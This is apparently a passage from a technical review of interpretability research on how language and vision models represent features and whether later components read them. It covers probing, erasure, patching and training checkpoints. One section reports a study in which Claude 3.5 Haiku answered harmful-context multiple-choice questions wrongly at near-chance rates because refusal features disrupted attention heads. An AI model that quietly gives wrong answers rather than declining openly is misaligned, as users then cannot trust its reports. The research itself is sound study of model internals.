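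They then tried LEACE, a method meant to remove all linear information about a property while doing as little other damage as possible. For grammatical role, it removed 41 directions, whereas the original method had needed 779 in their experiments. Removing grammatical role lowered word accuracy from 94.1 to 86.8 per cent. Removing the 45 parts of speech lowered it to 71.0 per cent, and removing the set of 12 lowered it to 90.2 per cent. Removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point each time. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

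When BERT had to guess hidden words instead, erasing phrase starts from the last layer lowered its score by 0.8 points, and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Erasing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. The negative result therefore applies only to visible words.

### When the information is no longer needed

Erasing a property from the last layer tests only whether the map that converts activations into word scores uses it. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT had used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they erased phrase boundaries from each layer in turn and had BERT guess hidden words, its guesses worsened most for layers 5 to 7 of 12, though the effect was still small.

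Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found a clearer case of information that stays in the activations after the model has used it. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb must agree with "boy", not with "keys". They hid the verb and checked whether BERT preferred "goes" to "go". They then erased the distinction between singular and plural, either at the noun or at the hidden verb, one layer at a time.

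A probe could recover the noun's grammatical number almost perfectly in every layer. However, erasing this information at the noun harmed agreement only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb harmed agreement only after layer 9. By the late layers, the information had reached the verb, and the copy at the noun no longer affected the verb's form. Much of the information had travelled through other words. Blocking attention from the verb to the noun reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent, while blocking attention from every word to the noun reduced it by up to 40 per cent.

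The late copy could still be useful when BERT has to predict the noun itself, because the final map must then distinguish "boy" from "boys" at that position. Lasri and colleagues measured only the choice of verb, so their results do not rule this out.

A vision transformer that counts objects shows a similar change with depth. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a twelve-layer model that learned to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, with perfect accuracy on new images. The shapes fill whole patches of the image, so the researchers could replace the activations of the tokens that belong to one object. A separate summary token collects information for the answer.

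Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and another contains only the same square. Copying the square's middle-layer activation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and copying it in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. Copying final-layer activations had no effect on the answer in either direction. By contrast, the probes could not reliably recover the count from object tokens in the middle layers, but their accuracy exceeded 90 per cent in the final layers.

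The architecture explains part of the final-layer result, because this classifier, like the one Shu studied, reads only the summary token after the last layer. Attention heads could still copy information from the object tokens in slightly earlier layers, but the patches show that information copied that late has little effect on the answer.

The middle-layer result shows that a probe can also miss information that the model uses. In tests with more objects, inserting the rectangle's activation from a four-object image into an image with only a rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2. Adding the activation of one square raised it to 3, but only in the seventh and eighth layers, and adding the activations of two squares never raised it to 4. The tokens may therefore carry partial information that the model combines later. If so, a probe for the total would do badly on any single token.

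The probes were also trained on little data. Huang and Chang used 1,000 images, three quarters of them for training, and sampled one object token from each. This gives about 750 training examples for a probe with 768 inputs, so low accuracy is only weak evidence that the count was absent. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all tested on this one model.

### When later signals outweigh it

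The summary token behaved differently from the object tokens. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from it with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information from the objects to the summary token. A patched count would remain in the residual stream, but later additions based on the original objects could outweigh it. They call this explanation preliminary. Blocking those additions after patching would test the explanation directly.

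In a language model, one signal can outweigh another inside a single attention head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer.

A score of 48.1 per cent on these questions is close to guessing, whereas a model that always withheld the correct answer would score zero. The result fits interference with the model's choice better than a consistent strategy of answering wrongly.

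The researchers considered three places where the correct answer might be lost:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful context changes which answer the model treats as correct | Compare a "correct answer" feature on the two options | The feature was stronger on the correct option in 93% of cases |
| Attention heads select the correct answer, but a later component reverses the choice | Measure where the heads that normally select answers attend | They often attended to the wrong option |
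| Refusal features stop these heads from selecting the correct answer | Steer against a refusal feature | Accuracy rose to 93% |

The refusal feature normally appears when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which means that much of the effect comes from those heads' attention. The feature reduced attention to text with features for harm, and this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. It barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature in the keys.

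The two signals add up in the attention scores. In an invented example, the "correct answer" feature adds 2 to the score of the correct option and nothing to the wrong one. The refusal feature subtracts 3 from the correct option, where the harm feature is strong, and 0.5 from the wrong option, where it is weak. The scores become −1 and −0.5, so the wrong option receives about 62 per cent of the attention split between them. If the refusal feature subtracted 3 from both options, it would not change how that attention is divided. This mechanism therefore requires the harm feature to be stronger on the correct answer.

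The steering experiments only partly support that account. Making the wrong option appear more harmful restored accuracy to 81 per cent, as expected from the example, but making the correct option appear less harmful did not reliably help. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and layers. Parts of the activations not captured by the learned features also interacted with the refusal feature.

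The correct answer is available in this case, and the heads still respond to it. The researchers restored accuracy by weakening a competing signal, without supplying the answer.

### When a change moves the probe but not the answer

Information can also have little effect on the output at the very position where the model produces its answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions incorrectly. They examined the residual stream after layer 20, just before the model answered "True" or "False". A probe for truth ranked true statements above false ones almost perfectly.

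They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features. The probe's score is then approximately

f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …,

where w is the probe's direction, each d is a feature's direction and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. They ranked features by the size of w · d, which measures alignment with the probe. A separate ranking used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. This is far more than chance would produce, but it leaves most of the probe's best-aligned features outside the other list.

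The researchers then ablated groups of 16 features. One group contained "shared" features, which ranked high in both lists. They chose another group by each feature's actual contribution to the probe's score, which reflects both alignment and strength.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
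| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the best-aligned features changed the probe's score three times as much as ablating the shared features, but changed half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much of the stream, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the smaller effect on answers. Ablating only the best-aligned features that were not shared still changed about 6 per cent of answers, so these features had a weak effect on the output.

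The study's title overstates these results. The features that contributed most to the probe's score also changed the most answers, and ablating the probe's entire direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers. Ranking features by alignment alone failed. The best-aligned features may not be the ones that matter on a particular text, even for the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0 contributes nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 10 contributes 3.

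In a test of 800 statements, ablating the shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40 to 33 per cent. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Removing 96 shared features changed 31 per cent of answers, but removing 126 changed only 10 per cent, because the additional features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared the features that produce a probe's score with those that increase the score of the next token. To trace these features, they replaced the MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the layers' outputs as sums of a few learned features. Researchers normally use such a network to trace the next token's score, and Palit and colleagues used it to trace the probe's score as well.

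They did this for four probes, with 50 prompts each, and ablated three groups of features. The table gives each probe's average score after each ablation, followed by the percentage of prompts for which the most likely next token changed.

| Probe | Original score | Only probe features removed | Only token features removed | Features in both sets removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
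| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing features that influenced only the probe cut the probe's score by more than half without changing the next token. Removing features that influenced only the token changed the token without cutting the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model's internal beliefs and its text generation use separate circuits that researchers could steer independently, and suggest that one could suppress a harmful concept inside a model without disrupting what it writes.

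This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers chose each group because it influenced one target and not the other, so some separation was to be expected. Token features that arise after the probe's layer also could not have changed its score. The two sets overlap considerably, since between 46 and 60 per cent of the features behind each probe's score also influenced the next token. Removing these shared features from the truthfulness circuit lowered the probe's score by 93 per cent and changed two thirds of the tokens.

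The next token was also a poor measure of whether the model used the concept. The model only had to continue the prompts, which included film reviews and factual statements, without judging whether a review was positive or a statement was true. A fairer test would remove the features that influenced only the probe while the model made such a judgement. If the answer stayed the same, the probe would be measuring something the model did not need even when reporting the concept. In that case, suppressing the probe's score would not suppress the concept's influence on what the model writes.

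The smaller Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern for toxicity, but its truthfulness probe was only 55 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing the features behind that probe barely changed its score, so this case provides little evidence about beliefs.

### Does anything else use the same representation?

A representation that does not affect the output is read selectively only if some other component uses it. Tiwari and colleagues measured only true-or-false answers, and Palit and colleagues measured only the next token. Neither experiment shows whether features that changed the probe's prediction without changing these outputs serve another task or are by-products that no component reads.

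Some evidence from BERT suggests that erasing one property can affect some predictions much more than others. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech, BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners, such as "the" and "a", fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while random removal did not lower it. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent, and random removal accounted for almost half of that fall. In a later study by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, which used visible words, erasure with LEACE lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners but not at all on nouns.

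Part of speech is more useful for predicting determiners than nouns because English has few determiners but thousands of nouns. This comparison does not quite show that BERT uses part of speech selectively, because determiners and nouns occur at different positions, where part of speech has different values. A stricter test would change only the part of speech encoded in a single activation and measure the effect on each word's score.

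Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT represents grammatical number the same way in nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun's number directions at the noun harmed agreement, as did erasing the verb's directions at the masked verb. Erasing the verb's directions at the noun did not harm agreement, and erasing the noun's directions at the masked verb did little harm. BERT therefore uses number at both positions but represents it differently at each.

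The multiple-choice study comes closer to following one representation through two outcomes. When the question is harmless, certain heads use the "correct answer" feature to select an option. The same heads still respond to that feature when the context is harmful, but the refusal signal changes which option the model selects, so it answers incorrectly.

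## How does reading develop and disappear during training?

A finished model contains information that its later components don't use. Researchers can find out how this happened by comparing checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. If a model represents a concept long before any component reads it, or stops reading a concept that it still represents, then representing a concept and reading it are separate properties of the network.

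### Readable from the first checkpoint

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed both through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. The study covers six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. One kind of task tested a plain contrast between answer formats. Three others added distracting cues, a strong prior expectation, or a related but wrong pattern.

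Xun took three measurements at each checkpoint:

- Internal readability is how well a linear probe on the residual stream separates the cases.
- Output readability is how well the model's own answer score separates them. The answer score is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token.
- Causal effect is how far the answer score moves when Xun adds one unit of the probe's direction to the stream.

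Both kinds of readability are scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To measure the causal effect, Xun added random directions of the same length as the probe direction at the same place, then calculated how many standard deviations the probe direction's effect was from the average effect of the random directions. Values between −2 and 2 counted as no effect.

The probes scored at least 0.99 on the development data at every model size and checkpoint. The other two measurements looked quite different, as the results for the largest model show.

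| Training step | Output readability | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.632 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

The output therefore trailed the probe by tens of thousands of steps. The delay before the causal effect cannot be measured because the effect never reliably appeared. Of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, 43 showed no effect, and about two would be expected to fall outside the band by chance. According to the study's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but Xun observed only that they became readable.

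Four of the five exceptions are negative, and they come from steps 1,000 and 2,000. All 12 results from those two checkpoints are negative, although most lie within the band. A negative result means that pushing the stream towards the correct answer made the models slightly less likely to give it. The 12 results are not independent, since the models share tasks and training data. But if the pattern is real, later components responded to the direction early in training, with the wrong sign, and then stopped, which would mean that reading disappeared rather than arrived late.

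### Was the intervention too weak?

Besides the comparison with random directions, Xun repeated the additions at several strengths and found that the effect stayed flat. Xun does not list the strengths, which weakens this result. A large enough addition in almost any direction disturbs a model, so the flat effect may mean that all the additions were small.

The test was also too coarse in the two largest models. A random direction typically moved the answer score by 0.029 logits in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion-parameter model, while the largest effect of a probe direction at any size or checkpoint was 0.016. Under Xun's rule, effects below this noise floor are unresolved, so these two models provide little evidence that later components did not use the direction.

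Xun also argues that models increasingly write the variable into the stream and increasingly ignore it. In the largest model, the stream's typical strength along the probe direction grew 57-fold, from 0.038 to 2.16. At the end of training, adding one unit changed the answer score by only about 0.1 per cent of that strength. However, this ratio falls whenever the strength grows and the effect of one unit stays the same, so a low value does not show that the model came to rely less on the direction. The added unit also shrank relative to the typical strength, from about 26 times that strength at step 1,000 to less than half of it at the end.

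Xun may also have tested the wrong direction. A wide residual stream can offer many directions that separate the same training examples, and the model uses only some of them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without regularization, a penalty on large weights, tend to find directions that interventions do not confirm the model uses. The paper recommends choosing the penalty's strength by intervention results instead of accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a fully trained model, where most of the features best aligned with a probe were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

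Distributed Alignment Search, which fits a direction to the results of interventions, would be a stronger test. If it also found no effective direction at a checkpoint where a probe succeeds, late reading would explain the failure much better than a badly chosen direction would.

### What the early probes may be finding

A probe that succeeds at step 1,000 may detect little more than the words in the prompt. Xun did not probe an untrained model, so the result does not show that training had created the representation by then.

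A study of moral language illustrates the problem. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, another open model, every 1,000 steps. At step 1,000, probes began to separate pairs of sentences that differed in a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted", and they averaged about 95 per cent accuracy on these by step 4,000. Only at about step 5,000 did probes begin to separate pairs whose moral sense depended on a combination of mild words, such as lying to protect someone or lying to humiliate them.

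Reblitz-Richardson cautions that such starting points partly reflect how easily the answer can be identified from individual words. A probe trained on three kinds of sentence also worked on a fourth that shared almost no contrasting words with them, which is better evidence that the model combines words. Xun's tasks had no comparable check, so part of the delay may be the time between detecting individual words and forming the concept.

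Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found signs of a different order of events. They studied 12 concepts, such as part of speech, in two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints starting at step 1. For each concept, they calculated what share of the loss gradient lay along the probe's directions. They compared this share with the average for random directions and subtracted the result for a probe trained on arbitrary labels. The loss gradient is the readout vector of the model's prediction error, so a high value means small changes along the concept's directions would affect the error unusually strongly.

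This sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and for 9 in the 1-billion-parameter model. On this measure, the rest of the network becomes sensitive to a set of directions before a probe can read the concept well from them.

The result depends on how one dates the sensitivity. When Wang and colleagues dated it to the step at which half of its total had accumulated, sensitivity came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. They also warn against treating the measure as evidence of use, since a probe's directions can contain other information correlated with the concept.

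They also measured behaviour for one grammatical skill, subject-verb agreement. In the smaller model, the probe improved fastest at about step 300, and the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at about step 1,400. So the output trailed the probe here too, but by about a thousand steps.

### Supplying a feature and waiting for readers

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) gave a trained model a new representation and tested whether the model would come to use it. They assigned 16 of the 3,072 coordinates of the residual stream in Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. These coordinates served as flags, with a high value if the text being generated required the concept and zero if it did not.

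Ye and Cui trained the model in two stages. In the first, they inserted the correct flag values at every layer while the model learned to predict text. In the second, they stopped inserting them and added a penalty for wrong values, so that the model learned to write the flags itself. They trained all the model's weights on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text.

To test for reading, they held the flags at chosen values while the model answered the prompt "Tell me a funny story". With the flags for animals and dogs on, the story was about a dog called Rover. With animals on and dogs off, it was about an owl and a squirrel. With animals, dogs and programming all on, it was about a dog that learned to code.

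They then trained probes on the other 3,056 coordinates at layer 10 and compared them with probes on the whole stream of the original model. Finance, which had no flag, served as a control.

| Concept | Original model, all coordinates | After training, without the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
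| Finance (control) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The model's own encodings of the five concepts had therefore become harder to read but had not vanished. Fixing the flags could still control the story, which suggests that later components relied much more on the flags than on the encodings that remained elsewhere.

The flags were useful from the first stage of training. They described what the whole text would need, so they could reveal that a story would involve a dog before the word appeared. A component that read them could predict the text better than one that relied on the prompt alone. Ye and Cui understate this when they describe the flags as inert and say that nothing in the training required the model to use them. The experiment shows that training can create readers for a useful feature at an arbitrary location.

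### Why gradient descent would favour the flag

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the prediction error. A small example shows how this can move a reader from one source to another. Suppose a flag always has strength 1 when a concept is present, while the model's own encoding has strength b. A reader gives them the weights u and v, so its output is u + vb. If the correct output is 1, the error is

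e = 1 − u − vb.

With the squared error ½e² and a step size η, one step of gradient descent makes these changes:

- u increases by ηe
- v increases by ηeb
- b increases by ηev

The last two changes show that an encoding and its reader depend on each other. A stronger encoding produces a larger change in the reader's weight, and a larger weight produces a larger change in the encoding. If both are zero, neither can start to grow. Masip and colleagues derive the general version of this rule in their toy model, where training pulls the directions of active features and their readers' weights towards each other. In such a model, representing and reading normally develop together, but they can separate when something else supports the encoding, such as the identity of the input words.

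Suppose u is 0 and v and b are both 0.8 when the flag first appears. The output is 0.64 and the error is 0.36. The first small step raises the output by 2.28ηe, of which the flag supplies ηe, or 44 per cent. The reader begins to use the flag because the flag reduces the error that the model's own encoding has left.

Once the output reaches 1, the error is zero and all three changes stop, leaving the old encoding in place. Error reduction therefore explains why the model starts to use the flag, but not why the old encoding fades.

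Weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could explain the fading. Let p be the share of the output that comes through the model's own encoding. The smallest possible sum of squares for the three numbers is

(1 − p)² + 2p = 1 + p².

This sum is lowest when p is zero. Using the flag only requires weights to read it, while using the model's own encoding also requires weights to produce it, so shrinking the weights favours the flag.

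Ye and Cui propose a different pressure, competition for space in the stream. Coordinates that hold a second copy of a concept can't be used for other features. Training on other features can overwrite that copy, and because the flag already supplies the information, losing the copy causes no error for training to correct. Reserving coordinates for the flag raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 coordinates and to 12.22 with 128. This shows that space matters, but not that competition for it caused the fading. Repeating the experiment with different widths and amounts of weight decay could separate the two explanations.

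### Components connect first and avoid each other later

The order in which ordinary models' weights change during training is also relevant to selective reading. Wang repeated the map of possible connections between components at several Pythia checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of head pairs whose alignment was more than two standard deviations above or below chance, with separate figures for connections through the keys and through the values.

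| Model and step | Keys above | Keys below | Values above | Values below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, 0 | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Pythia-160m, 1,000 | 61% | 0% | 15% | 7% |
| Pythia-160m, 4,000 | 48% | 17% | 22% | 45% |
| Pythia-160m, 143,000 | 50% | 27% | 21% | 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 1,000 | 79% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 4,000 | 80% | 2% | 46% | 9% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 143,000 | 55% | 14% | 27% | 50% |

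Strong alignment appears within the first thousand steps, but most avoidance (alignment below chance) develops later. In the larger model, more than half of the value connections were above chance at step 1,000, and half were below chance at the end of training.

This suggests that heads begin by using much the same part of the stream and later learn to use different parts. Selective reading would then develop partly through the loss of early, indiscriminate connections. The map cannot confirm this for any particular concept, because it measures weights, not responses to features. The early alignment may also just reflect a few directions that dominate every head's weights.

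Such comparisons need reliable checkpoints. Wang found that the public files for steps 0 and 16,000 of Pythia-2.8B contained the finished model's weights, and excluded them from the analysis. Xun independently found that some files for that model had identical weights despite different step labels. A study that used the mislabeled step 0 file would have wrongly concluded that a feature and its readers were already complete at the start of training.

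### Losing a feature or losing its readers

When a network learns a new task, it often gets worse at an old one. Masip and colleagues distinguish two causes. The network may encode the old task's features less distinctly, or it may still encode them well, but its later weights no longer read them correctly.

They measure how distinct an encoding is by its allocated capacity. For a feature with the vector φᵢ, this is

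Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / sum over all features j of (φᵢ · φⱼ)².

Suppose two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has a capacity of 1. If the first vector rotates to (0.8, 0.6), it overlaps with the other and its capacity falls to about 0.74. If it then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to about 0.41, and later layers cannot restore what is lost through this mixing.

Suppose instead that both vectors rotate by a quarter turn, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both capacities remain 1, but a reader with weights (1, 0) no longer responds to its old feature and responds negatively to the other one. New weights would completely restore the reader's original responses. Until the weights change, a newly trained probe would easily detect the old feature even though the reader does not respond to it.

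Masip and colleagues tested for this in a vision transformer that learned five pairs of image classes in sequence, with a separate output classifier for each pair. They tracked each feature's direction with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns shared features for several versions of a model. For each old task, they then built a new classifier from the features' current directions, weighting each feature by its original importance. If the old classifier had become less accurate only because the features' directions had changed, the new one should have restored the accuracy.

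The repair worked for the first task but helped the others very little. The important features' vectors had also become shorter, while their overlap with other features had changed little. Masip and colleagues conclude that fading caused most of the damage in this case.

This failure is less clear evidence than a successful repair would have been, because the crosscoder only approximates the model's features and may have missed information that a better classifier could use. The researchers call the results preliminary. The experiment therefore shows how to distinguish a lost encoding from a lost reader, but does not establish how often each occurs in language models.

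### Which features should gain many readers?

The same toy model suggests why some features might have many readers and others only a few. Suppose a feature is never active at the same time as any other. Training then brings the dot product of a reader's weights with the feature's vector to

(average of target × feature strength) / (average of feature strength squared).

If the feature has strength 1 in half of the examples, and the reader's target is 1 in exactly those examples, the value is 0.5/0.5, or 1. If the target averages zero when the feature is present, the value is 0, and the reader's weights end up at right angles to the feature. A feature that helps with many tasks should therefore gain many readers, as in broadcast, while one that helps with few tasks should have selective readers.

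This is a conjecture about language models, because none of these training studies compared the number of a feature's readers with the number of tasks that need it. It may also have exceptions. Features in real text are often active together, so the value for one feature also depends on how strongly the reader relies on the others. If a feature is never active while a reader is being trained, the rule does not train that reader to ignore it, so the reader might respond when an experimenter adds the feature artificially. In Masip and colleagues' simulations, increasing the number of readers made networks forget more, because there were fewer directions in which new training left old features undisturbed.

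One could test the conjecture by training small transformers on a fixed set of tasks and varying how many of them require a particular feature. The feature would have to occur equally often in every version, since frequency alone could affect how strongly a model represents it. If path patching then showed more readers in the models where more tasks required the feature, that would directly support the conjecture.

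## How can one test whether a given component reads a feature?

Counting the readers of a feature requires a reliable test for a single reader. Most of the experiments described so far carry out only part of such a test. The Claude language experiment, for example, changed a concept and recorded the answers, but did not measure any component. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular attention head or neuron in an open-weights model reads "this text is Spanish". A full test would have six steps:

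1. Find the feature's direction by two independent methods.
2. Check that the feature is equally strong at all the positions and in all the tasks under comparison.
3. List the components that might read it, using weights, gradients or attribution graphs.
4. Change the feature in the input of one candidate and leave every other component's input alone.
5. Measure the change in that candidate's own output and, separately, in the model's answer.
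6. Repeat the test for other components, positions and tasks.

### Finding the direction

Researchers can find a direction by comparing inputs, for example by subtracting the average activation on French passages from the average on Spanish ones. A direction found this way may be a by-product that no component reads. Researchers can also start from effects, as the J-lens does. This may find a direction that changes the model's answer when an experimenter shifts activations along it, even though activations hardly vary along it in ordinary text.

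The methods can also disagree because each finds a direction with a different use. *MicroLens* (2026) compared a word's J-lens direction with its unembedding direction. Writing along the unembedding direction determined the model's output at that position, while writing along the J-lens direction changed what later tokens read from that position. For this reason, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the J-lens to a different kind of language model, treats success at decoding and success at intervention as separate questions.

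Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example of two methods that agree. They studied the name task that Merullo and colleagues also used, in which GPT-2 small has to copy the name that occurs only once. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 for the feature that represents whether the repeated name came first or second, using both the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention and Distributed Alignment Search.

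The cosine between the two directions was 0.78, far above chance. Patching either direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order made the model score the wrong name above the correct one on average. Both methods start from effects, so their agreement alone would not show that the feature varies along these directions in ordinary text, but a separate check showed that both directions clearly distinguished the two orders.

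### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues also showed that a patch can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is always x. The first number has no effect on the output, the second could affect it but is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

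Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two runs differ by 4 in the first number and are the same in the second. The patch spreads this difference over both numbers, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third number, which normally carries the signal. It does so by transferring variation from the first number, which has no effect on the output, to the second, which is normally inactive.

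They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity don't affect the layer's output. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find a direction for name order in the neuron activations of the layer-8 MLP.

| What the researchers patched in the layer-8 MLP | Reduction in the preference for the correct name |
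|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% |
| All the neurons | −8% |

Patching all the layer's neurons slightly increased the preference. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, this patch should have reduced the preference too. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

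Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction everyone considers genuine would also fail the test in the second row of the table. In the toy network, that direction is (0, 0, 1), the number that carries the signal. Its part along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of the effect disappears.

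This calculation depends on the length of the vector, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length one. Rescaling removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss even larger. The patch now adds 1.6 to the second number and 0.8 to the third, so the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also keeps its full effect under this version of the test. The network has a single output, which only one direction affects, so removing the ineffective part of either vector leaves that same direction. The toy network therefore can't settle whether the test is sound for a real layer, where hundreds of directions matter.

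Wu and colleagues' broader objection is stronger. Real inputs often change an activation partly along directions that don't affect later components. In the toy network, changing the input always changes both the first and third numbers. So a direction can describe a real difference between inputs even if part of it has no effect on later components.

They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a single component rarely determines an answer alone and that three components with effects of this size would change it. Even if Makelov and colleagues are right about the size of the effect, the full-layer patch suggests that the layer does not produce this effect on ordinary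 sentences.

Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem because everything that earlier components write at a position passes through it. They also found no direction in the stream after layer 8 that is irrelevant to the queries of all later heads. A direction there can be irrelevant to the three name-copying heads and still affect other heads, so a test for selective reading must specify which component is reading.

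### Checking that the feature is equally present

A probe can work equally well in two tasks even when the feature is stronger in one of them. Suppose the Spanish and French versions of a passage differ by 5 units along the feature's direction when the model has to name the language, and by 1 unit when it has to continue the text. A probe could separate the versions perfectly in both tasks. But swapping the languages would change a reader's input five times as much in the first task, and the reader might seem selective for this reason alone.

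The researcher can either choose positions where the differences match or make a change of the same size in both tasks. The feature is best measured just before each candidate reader, after the model has rescaled the stream. A probe trained on one task should also work on the other without retraining, since two separately trained probes could detect different features.

### Listing candidate readers

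Models have too many components for a researcher to test each one thoroughly. The composition score can suggest candidates from the weights alone, while gradients also take account of the text. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, estimate how a later layer k responds to a feature with direction v as

response ≈ J_k v,

where J_k contains the rates at which the layer's output changes with each coordinate of its input. They developed the method to interpret the features of sparse autoencoders. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the words that its direction promotes directly have no common theme. Once the method includes the responses of later layers, the top words include "forestry", "deforestation" and "forest". The feature's meaning therefore becomes visible only through the layers that read it.

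Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small set of directions. They calculated the responses of all later layers to 1,000 features from each layer. They then fitted a linear map from features to responses for each pair of layers, restricting every map to 64 dimensions. The outputs of two maps overlapped by 0.57 on average if the maps ended at the same layer, and by 0.15 if they ended at different layers. An overlap of 1 means the two sets of directions are the same, while random sets would average about 0.08.

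This comparison does not quite test the hypothesis, because it uses the directions in which layers write their responses. Suppose two layers read the first coordinate of the stream, but one writes to the second coordinate and the other to the third. Their overlap would be zero even though they read the same coordinate. Comparing the input sides of the maps would be a better test. The method also treats each layer as a whole, so it cannot identify a particular head or neuron.

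They also found that, in Gemma-3-1B, the estimated effect of a layer-7 feature varied so much between texts that its average accounted for only about 11 per cent of the effects' squared size, compared with 80 per cent at layer 22. An average over many texts could therefore miss a component that reads a feature only in some of them, which suggests calculating the responses separately for each task.

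The nodes of an attribution graph are features, and its edges estimate how much one feature affects another on particular texts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for subject-verb agreement in text such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". They used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features and an error term for what the features miss. They estimated the effects from gradients and kept those above a threshold.

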